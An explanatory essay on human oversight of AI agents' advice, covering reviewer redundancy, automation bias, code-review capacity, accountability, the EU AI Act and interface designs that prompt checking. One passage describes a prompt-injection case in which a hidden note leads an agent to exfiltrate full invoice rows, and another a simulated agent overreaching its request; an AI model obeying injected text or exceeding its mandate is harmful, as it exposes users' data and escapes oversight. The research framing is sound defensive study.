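Suppose one reviewer catches 40% of the errors in agents' instructions, which is about the rate at which programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment resolved silent defects. If a second reviewer also misses 60%, independently of the first, both will miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the errors. A third such reviewer would reduce this to about 22%.

Two reviewers' misses are independent only if the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. That is rarely true, because some errors are harder for everybody, as they were in the programming experiment. Suppose half of an agent's errors are easy and each reviewer catches 70% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 10%. Each reviewer still catches 40% overall, but together they miss 45%, because the second reviewer catches most of the remaining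 easy errors but very few of the hard ones.

Reviewers may also rely on each other. If each catches a quarter fewer errors of both kinds because someone else is also checking, most of the benefit of a second reviewer disappears.

| Who checks | Errors missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60 |
| Two independent reviewers | 36 |
| Two reviewers who find the same errors hard | 45 |
| The same two, each catching a quarter fewer | 54 |

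Two independent reviewers will miss more errors than one reviewer alone if each person's catch rate falls from 40% when working alone to below about 22.5% when working in a pair.

Two reviewers who rely on the same evidence can make the same mistake, much as they can when both find a case difficult. A second engineer at Amazon who consulted the same outdated wiki would therefore have added nothing.

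The history of code inspection also suggests that reviewers should work separately. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976, in which reviewers had assigned roles and a moderator led a meeting. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. Lawrence Votta later found that reviewers identified most defects while preparing alone, and a further comparison found no significant difference between inspections with and without meetings. A company could therefore ask the second reviewer to write down any problems before reading the first reviewer's verdict, which takes little effort and keeps the two judgements separate.

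### Crews and shared monitoring

Airliners normally have two pilots, and aviation relies heavily on the second. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce and to follow its directions when other information contradicted them.

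In Skitka's earlier experiment, students working alone missed 41% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people with that error rate checked independently, both would miss about 17% of those events. The crews showed no such improvement, but the result doesn't establish whether their members trusted the aid for the same reasons or relied on each other.

Other experiments tested shared monitoring more directly. In *Human Redundancy in Automation Monitoring*, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) found that people checked an automated system less when another person was also responsible for checking it. Cymek (2018) found the same tendency and stated the practical result in her title, *Redundant Automation Monitoring: Four Eyes Don't See More Than Two, If Everyone Turns a Blind Eye*. Psychologists call this tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone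 "social loafing".

Some of the reduction is sensible from each person's point of view. If a partner already catches 40% of the errors, a second check can help only with the other 60%, so it is less useful than a check by someone working alone. But the partner may reason in the same way, and then each person cuts back because they expect a level of care that the other no longer provides.

Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues tested something similar with managers reviewing business documents. Head Topics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*, a Japanese news summary, describes the study's design. The 813 managers included in the analysis had 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had written the documents, others that a human colleague called Alex had, and others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had. Across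 the whole sample, these descriptions made no significant difference to how many errors the managers found or how often they asked for a further check.

Managers whose companies already listed AI agents on the organisation chart responded differently. They found 17% fewer errors when the documents came from the "AI employee" than when they came from the tool, and they asked for more additional checks. The researchers call this a "hot potato effect", after the children's game in which players hurry to pass an object on. This subgroup was probably small. In the wider survey of 1,261 managers, 23% worked at such companies, and the same share of the experiment's participants would be about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each description.

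Whether a second review was free had a much larger effect. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), 98% of managers in the control group asked for a second review when it was free, compared with 45% when it carried a cost. A company that makes second reviews free may therefore receive more requests than its reviewers can handle. First reviews may also be less careful, because the first reviewer knows that someone else will check.

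### When a whole forum is the second reviewer

A forum thread resembles an extreme version of shared monitoring. Thirty people may read an agent's answer, and any of them could object, but the protection this gives depends on how many of them check the answer. If each reader independently has a 10% chance of checking, the chance that at least one does is about 96%. If each reader's chance falls to 1% because they assume someone else has checked, the chance that anyone does is only about 26%. A larger audience helps only if each reader's chance of checking falls more slowly than the audience grows.

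The readers also can't see whether others have checked. In a two-person crew, one pilot can notice that the other hasn't looked at a gauge, but in a thread, someone who verified the answer and found it correct often leaves no trace, just like someone who scrolled past it. An answer with 200 views and no objections may look as if 200 people accepted it, even if none of them opened the documentation.

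Even a careful reader may see the instruction too late, because nothing in an ordinary thread makes the employee with the access rights wait. That employee may carry it out five minutes after it appears, while the colleague who knows the system is at lunch.

A company can deal with both problems by assigning the check to one person before anyone acts. For an instruction that changes permissions, the thread could show "not yet checked" until a named colleague records what they looked at. The next reader can work out what remains unchecked from a note such as "I compared the group's members with the live system", but not from a thumbs-up. If two people must check, one could check the source and the other the scope. Neither could then assume that the other was doing their part, but the company would lose the benefit of two people examining the same thing.

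Nobody appears to have tested these arrangements in a company forum. The experiments on shared monitoring used small groups with clearly defined tasks. People in a forum may be more willing to correct an agent than a colleague, since the agent won't be embarrassed, but that willingness would help only after somebody had noticed a mistake.

### When agents write more than people can review

Software teams leave better records of checking than forums do. Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed code changes that colleagues can comment on and approve before the changes are merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull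 requests merged per engineer within twelve months, and the company met it in ten.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of developers reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
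| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total amount of human review rose even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests before the growth, there were about 310 afterwards. If the shares in the table apply to those two totals, the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so most of the additional comments probably came from additional reviewers. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled.

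When people have twice as much to review and comment no more often than before, they have probably spent less time on each item, although a reviewer may also read a change closely and have nothing to say. The company also let more work bypass these reviewers. Among merged pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more to complete in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the increase. The company's overall times fell because fewer pull requests went through this slower kind of review.

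The reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labeled as AI-authored were about as likely as the others to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. The decline in human review therefore seems to be due more to reviewers' limited capacity than to trust in AI.

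*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, pull requests with traceable use of AI had a lower human review rate than other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. This suggests that a relatively small number of prolific contributors, whose work gets less review, account for much of the difference. In one group, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In the group's repositories that were active throughout, it fell less, to about 40%.

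The evidence from open-source projects is less consistent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI help closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got their AI-assisted work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by humans alone. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), however, found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than human ones, although agents' pull requests merged slightly faster. Scrutiny evidently depends on the project and the kind of change as well as on who or what wrote it.

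### What unchanged revert rates can show

Less human review did not produce an obvious rise in mistakes at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request than after merging other pull requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra bug fixes appear to reflect more work overall rather than repairs to AI code.

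He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It does not show that people reviewed the code carefully, because a team reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem. An unnoticed defect does not affect the revert rate, and neither would the billing command described earlier.

At least three explanations fit these figures. Reviewers may have concentrated on the riskiest changes and let the others through, which would be a good use of limited attention. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Or human review may never have prevented many reverts, so reducing it would hardly affect them, though the company may have lost other benefits. The changes the company labelled as AI-authored may also have been safer to begin with. Researchers would need to know which defects existed and who had the chance to find them to choose between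 these explanations.

The second account deserves some caution because Kamalı and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers with AI assistance identify more of the minor issues but no more of the severe ones. An automated reviewer could therefore fill a pull request with useful small corrections and mislead the human who approves it into thinking the review was thorough.

He and colleagues recommend that companies plan review capacity along with output, set targets for the coverage and depth of review, and decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. The third is probably the most useful for agent-written instructions, because if nobody has time to review an instruction, the company should have decided to allow that beforehand, not find out after an incident.

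### When accountability reduces errors

An employee who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to check it even when a colleague is also checking. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of accountability on students performing a flight simulation with an automated aid. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other parts of the task did not have the same benefit.

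What a company holds people accountable for therefore matters. An administrator who expects to explain why a group needed access has a reason to find out, while one whose manager counts closed tickets has a reason to run the agent's command quickly. The software company in He and colleagues' study publicly counted merged pull requests, and each one counted the same whether the reviewer had read the change closely or just clicked "approve".

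Professional pilots responded differently. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' 1998 engine-fire study, telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Working pilots may already expect to answer for their flying, which could explain why the instruction made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. This is a correlation, so conscientious pilots may simply have felt more accountable and also checked more. Experienced engineers may respond more like the pilots than the students.

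Accountability is useful when employees know before they make a decision that they will have to explain it and that accuracy counts, and when they have the time and information to check. Meta's remark that its engineer should have "known better" came after the exposure and could not have influenced it. Such blame might make other employees more careful, but it might also make them less willing to admit that a change came from an agent's advice. Investigators already struggle to trace changes back to agents' advice, so a company that punishes disclosure could make its next incident harder to understand.

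### Who answers for an agent's mistake

Many companies have not decided who is accountable when an AI system makes a consequential mistake. Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe included this question in a survey on AI at work that they led for Wharton and the consulting firm GBK Collective, published in October 2026 as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report*. According to Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of the more than 1,000 business leaders surveyed named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. About 10% chose the AI vendor, and about 10% were unsure.

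Some disagreement is reasonable, because companies have different rules and more than one party can be responsible. A risk team can be responsible for a missing control while an employee is responsible for a careless decision, and a question that allows only one answer can't show this. But Korst's experience suggests that the disagreement often reflects a lack of thought. According to *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh, he told Bloomberg that senior leaders most often responded that they had never considered who would be responsible.

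According to the same article, 48% of the managers surveyed let AI do work that a person must approve, 35% use it for drafts or suggestions and leave the final decision to a person, and 17% let it run on its own with monitoring or spot checks. So 83% nominally rely on a person to stop mistakes, but the managers surveyed disagree about who would be accountable for a missed mistake.

The phrase "the employee using the agent" is also ambiguous when an agent writes instructions. At Meta, one engineer ran the agent and another employee acted on its answer, so the phrase could describe either. Responsibility is simpler when one person sets up the agent. Entrepreneur relates an example from Leeron Walter of Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software. An employee at a retailer set up a bot to automate customer emails. Because of a mistake in its prompt, the bot wrongly told over 18,000 people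 within six hours that the retailer had refunded or cancelled their orders. That employee both wrote the bot's instructions and ran it, but in a forum these jobs may be done by people who have never spoken to each other.

A company can decide in advance who is responsible for what with each kind of instruction. The person who asks an agent for an answer could be responsible for reading it before posting it. The person who carries out the instruction could be responsible for its scope, and the owner of the data for approving access. The risk team would then be accountable for whether these people had the time and tools to do their parts.

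### When human oversight becomes a cover

Holding a person responsible for oversight is fair only if that person can do it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the evidence suggests people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because officials can point to the human overseer as a safeguard instead of asking whether they should use the algorithm at all.

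Green's concern is that officials adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected because they think a human reviewer will catch its errors. Adding a reviewer could then increase the total harm, even if the reviewer catches some mistakes. Weak human review would still be worth having if everyone understood its limits and acted accordingly.

Green wants government agencies to justify using an algorithm, provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and submit both to public review before they go ahead. This puts the burden on the institution instead of the reviewer. He does not propose simply removing the reviewer, which would often be worse, because even a reviewer who catches only 40% of harmful instructions prevents 40% of the harm.

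Green wrote about governments, and a private company has no equivalent of democratic approval for its internal chat assistant. His demand for evidence transfers more easily. Before a company describes an agent as safe because "a human carries out every change", it could find out how often its employees stop a wrong one. (How to measure this is a separate question.)

Oversight that consists only of approval is especially hard to defend. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that a person who understands nothing about an agent's output can still satisfy a rule to approve or reject it. He proposes that every consequential choice come with a statement of the condition that would have changed it, in a form a third party can test.

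For the earlier billing ticket, the administrator might write, "Approved because the finance group contains only permanent staff; I would refuse if it included contractors." Anyone could then look up the group and find the 12 contractors. If the record contained only the word "approved", there would be no stated reason to check. Lumbroso acknowledges that someone can still invent a plausible condition, but a check can show that a condition is false. He supports the proposal with episodes from his own work, which he calls illustrations rather than controlled evidence, so we don't know whether it would help reviewers catch more errors. Writing down conditions would also take time, which is a good reason to ask for them only when a change could do serious harm.

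### The European Union's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls "automation bias". The Act mentions this tendency particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which comes close to describing an agent that only advises.

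Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use these systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. This partly answers Green's concern, because a company that gave the task to an untrained employee with no power to refuse would not comply. But awareness of a bias is a modest standard, and training in how to evaluate a language model's output did not protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial.

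Article 14 requires a second reviewer only when a high-risk system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The deployer may not act on the match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Separate checks matter for the reasons given in the arithmetic above, although two people who examine the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

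These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for most uses the Act lists, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

Many workplace assistants will remain outside the high-risk rules even then, because the classification depends mainly on what a system is for. The listed uses include recruitment, decisions about promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers' performance, and some uses in education, essential services, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that answers engineers' questions about databases normally would not, even if following one of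 its answers could expose the records of millions of customers.

Other laws still apply to the result. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to protect personal data with appropriate technical and organisational measures. The company must also generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. These duties are the same whether an employee followed an agent, a wiki or their own judgement. They give the company a legal reason to control the changes employees make, but they do not specify how to design an assistant so that employees question its advice.

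### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. This voluntary guidance covers agents in general rather than a list of high-risk uses. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help its users act responsibly.

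The part on accountability says organisations should allocate responsibilities among the people who build, deploy and use agents, and define when an agent needs human approval, such as before an irreversible or high-stakes action. It also warns about automation bias, particularly towards agents that have been reliable in the past, and recommends that organisations audit whether their human oversight remains effective.

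An approval point of this kind would probably not stop a bad forum answer, because posting text is neither irreversible nor obviously dangerous. A company that wanted to apply the framework to advice would have to require approval for the change the employee makes. It would also have to audit its oversight of instructions that employees carried out themselves.

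## Prompts, explanations and training that make people check

Second reviewers, accountability and legal duties help only if somebody looks beyond the agent's text. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments relevant to systems that give people information on an organisation's behalf, including employers' own knowledge tools. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it against another source, and letting the result change a decision. An employee can doubt an instruction and carry it out anyway, or check it in the wrong place and find no problem. Most of the experiments measured only whether people relied on the answer, so when a remedy fails, it is often unclear whether people had no doubts or had doubts they couldn't resolve.

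### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. Doctors have used versions of it for years, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The theory is that people usually judge advice by a rule of thumb, such as "this system is normally right", and rarely examine the advice itself unless something interrupts them.

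In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three "forcing" versions of a task, which delayed an AI's suggestion, in an experiment with 199 people on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. In the forcing versions, participants made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Other versions showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or offered no AI.

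| Choosing which ingredient to remove | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | n/a |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed because, judging from the figures, accuracy on the questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to about 67%. Forcing is therefore worthwhile only where following bad advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice. The three versions of forcing did not differ significantly.

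Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. Their evidence is mainly that, when the AI was wrong, better performance correlated with lower trust in the system and less desire to use it. But noticing the AI's mistakes could have caused the low ratings. On average, participants rated their wish to use the forcing designs at 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for the designs that showed the suggestion immediately, a difference that could be due to chance. They did find the forcing designs more complex.

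The benefit also varied with "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys demanding thought. Among people who scored high on it, the forcing designs reduced the share who followed wrong suggestions from 77% to 57%. Among low scorers, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But correct choices of which ingredient to remove rose by similar amounts in the two groups (21 and 17 points). The groups differed more clearly on the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. Correct complete decisions on the questions the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to about 6% among low scorers. High scorers also liked the forcing designs less than the immediate ones, so the employees who benefit most from such a design may be the most likely to complain about it.

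Making people answer first is awkward when they asked for help because they don't know the answer. An engineer who has to guess a database command before seeing the agent's version will mostly waste time. Asking the engineer to predict what a command will affect is more reasonable, since this requires less technical knowledge than writing one.

### Questions about an AI's plan

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on material closer to an agent's instruction. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks and drafts based on those plans. Three of the plans contained a planted error, either a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps.

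Participants first judged whether the work was ready. One group then only had to click "Proceed". A second group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A third had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A fourth did both tasks.

None of the groups that answered questions differed significantly from the "Proceed" group in how often they accepted faulty work, although according to the paper's abstract, the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. The only significant difference was between the two groups that answered a single question. The "what if" group accepted faulty work most often of the four groups, and the assumptions group least often.

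The paper's adjusted analysis of accuracy gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the "Proceed" group, the opposite of the raw ranking. It also shows participants doing better on the tasks with errors, while the raw figures show them doing worse. The researchers may therefore have reversed the outcome variable. The safest interpretation is that the experiment did not show forcing questions to be better than a plain button.

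Participants nevertheless found the "what if" question more helpful. A company that chose its prompts based on employees' preferences could have chosen the one with the highest over-reliance.

The questions may have come too late. Participants had already read the plan and the draft and judged whether they were ready, whereas some people in the meal experiment chose before the AI's suggestion could influence them. The questions also had no right or wrong answers, so participants could answer them without discovering anything.

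Asking people to think even earlier, before the agent starts work, has also had disappointing results. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action. Another wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". (A third group left the decisions to an AI reviewer.)

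People who decided on every action let through about 40% of the actions that exceeded the request. In the group with rules, 148 of 245 such actions (60%) went through. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 actions when the agent asked.

They also saw fewer requests, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. If approval fatigue were the main problem, fewer requests should have made them more careful. Having written rules may have made them feel protected, but Yan compared complete designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment can't establish the reason. It does suggest that a company shouldn't expect employees to decide more carefully just because they set their own preferences.

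### One instruction, presented two ways

Suppose an outside designer can't open a company's logo file, and an employee asks an agent for help. The agent writes, "Open the sharing settings for the Marketing folder and choose 'Anyone with the link'. The designer will then be able to open the logo." The employee has permission to make this change. The company could show the instruction with only an approve button, or it could ask the employee to state the change's expected effect before approving it.

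| | Approve button alone | Expected effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Text under the instruction | "Approve" | "How many files will this open, and to whom?" |
| What the employee does | Clicks the button | Types "1 file, to the designer" |
| What the software shows next | "Sharing settings updated" | "312 files, to anyone with the link", beside the employee's answer |
| What the employee can do then | Nothing, unless they notice a problem | Cancel, share only the logo, or continue |

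With only the button, the employee can approve the change while thinking only about the logo. In the other version, they have to make a prediction that the software can show to be wrong. Seeing 312 files when they predicted one gives them a specific reason to stop.

The question asks for a number because an employee could answer "What will this change do?" by copying the agent's second sentence, which is true but leaves out the other 311 files. The question also has to come before the correct number is shown, since an employee who has already seen the number can type it without having made a prediction.

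No experiment has tested this exact design. Results from Buçinca and colleagues give some reason to expect it to help, but those from Ghosh and colleagues raise some doubt. Like a preview, the design covers only effects that software can calculate, and the employee can still click "continue". Employees who face 40 such questions a day will probably start typing any answer that lets them continue.

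### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An agent's bad explanation often makes a bad instruction more convincing. Lumbroso summarises a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Readers may assume the system is competent because it gives an explanation, without examining the explanation.

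In follow-up work from 2023, which Lumbroso also cites, Chen and colleagues found that showing people how much each feature contributed to an AI's answer had the same drawback, but showing them examples they could reason from improved their decisions.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that these results arise because people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, people will often skip both and accept the answer. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

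Across five studies, 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its answer, while others also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the error.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, but made no detectable difference in the small and medium ones. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", did no better than no explanation, even though they described the same route. To check them, participants would have had to trace each word on the maze, which took nearly as much effort as solving it.

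A several-paragraph explanation of a database command is more like the written directions than the highlighted route, because the reader has to translate each sentence into tables, accounts and permissions before they can tell whether it is right. A list of the accounts that would gain access is closer to the highlighted route, but only if it comes from the live system.

In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. That result is less useful than it looks, because the software had to detect where the AI had gone wrong to change the colour, and software that can do that reliably could usually block the instruction instead.

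Rewards mattered as well. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents, over-reliance fell. A simplified version of their reasoning is that checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the instruction is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal this, *L* is the loss if the employee carries out a wrong instruction, and *c* is the cost of checking. Suppose 5% of instructions are wrong and a mistake takes two hours to repair. A check that always finds the error is worth up to six minutes, and one that finds half of the errors is worth three.

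The employee's *L* may be much smaller than the company's. If an instruction exposes customer records, the employee may lose an afternoon while the company and its customers lose far more. Skipping the check can then make sense for the employee even though it is bad for everyone else. A better explanation lowers *c* or raises *q*, but it doesn't bring the employee's *L* closer to the company's.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to requests from agents. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request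 to an earlier step.

Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Exact action, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
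| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not flag this as breaking the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to judge that.

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the combined effect reduced unsafe approvals by another eight points compared with the log, but the adjusted estimate ranged from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. It did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 of these with either screen. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, where an interface helped people find errors in agents' records faster but increased their false confidence.

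Suppose a company's employees review 1,000 requests a month, 5% of them unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, replacing the short description with the last screen would reduce unsafe approvals from about 28 to 12. Employees would also wrongly reject about 135 legitimate requests instead of 79, and spend nearly five more hours on reviews. The benefit could be smaller in practice, because half of the experiment's requests were unsafe and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

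### What expressions of uncertainty change

An agent could also say when it is unsure. This should direct readers to the instructions that most need checking, provided that the agent's uncertainty reliably predicts its errors and that readers respond to it.

Stating an AI's confidence as a percentage may not be enough to make people check its advice. In one version that Buçinca and colleagues tested, the AI stated its confidence whenever it was uncertain, and participants did no better than with the explanation alone.

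Expressions of uncertainty appear to have more effect in the first person. In a 2024 experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues showed people a search engine's answers to medical questions, which were generated with a language model. Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" made participants less likely to agree with the answers and more accurate overall. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person wording reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it.

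*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested highlighting the uncertain parts of a language model's advice on law-school admission questions and numerical estimates. On the estimates, participants who saw the highlighting were less likely to adopt the model's number with little or no change. A plain disclaimer had a similar effect. But reducing agreement is useful only if most of the advice people reject is wrong, and according to the paper, a remedy that works on one task may fail on another.

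None of this wording makes an answer easier to check. A reader who sees "I'm not sure" still has to find the right document or person. The wording also doesn't help much when an agent accurately repeats an outdated page, as the tool at Amazon may have done, because the agent might express no doubt.

Selective warnings can also make the instructions without warnings look safer than they are. Suppose an agent expresses doubt about half of its wrong instructions and a tenth of its right ones. Out of 1,000 instructions with 50 errors, it would flag 120, of which 25 would be wrong. The other 25 errors would be among the 880 unflagged instructions, which employees might check less than they did before the agent gave warnings, because it seemed sure of them.

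Blanchard and colleagues cite one promising result, in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy. Before asking employees to rely on an agent's stated doubts, a company would need to test whether they match the agent's errors.

### General warnings and experience of real failures

The simplest training is to tell employees that the agent can be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they reviewed. In one experiment with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives employees no reason to check one answer rather than another.

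Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising. The review cites work by Cabrera and colleagues, in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. For an office agent, the description might be "often gives outdated steps for changing permissions". Somebody would have to keep the description current, since an update to the agent or its documents could fix that weakness and introduce another.

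In a 2008 study, the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with help from an automated aid. During training, some participants saw the aid fail, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. The researchers concluded that such training could reduce complacency but might not be enough on its own.

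People can easily agree with a warning that a system makes mistakes and then forget it, but catching or missing a mistake shows them what one looks like and how convincing it can be. The programmers who resolved more silent defects after seeing their earlier results had a similar experience. A company could train new employees on its own agent's past errors, for example by giving them the advice from the outdated wiki and asking them to find the problem before they see the answer.

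None of these experiments tested people again months later, so how long the effect lasts is unknown. The programming experiment found tentative evidence that one correct task may undo the effect of a visible failure. Seeing failures in a course last year may therefore do little to make employees check an instruction they read today. Repeating the exercise is a sensible precaution, but there is no evidence on how often to do so.

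More training in general is not an obvious answer either. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were misled despite their course, although the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped somewhat. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical studies in which interventions at the moment of decision improved diagnoses more than educational ones did. This fits the idea that people often know how to check but don't when they are busy.

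### Checklists, rotation and the state of the evidence

Checklists are common in medicine and aviation, but there is little evidence on whether they help employees catch an agent's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports a preliminary study in which a checklist made a language model worse at reviewing code. The model judged 10 of 30 pairs of code samples correctly without the checklist but only 5 or 6 with it, because it declared more code safe after working through the list. People might behave differently, but an employee who has ticked every box could also stop looking for problems the list omits.

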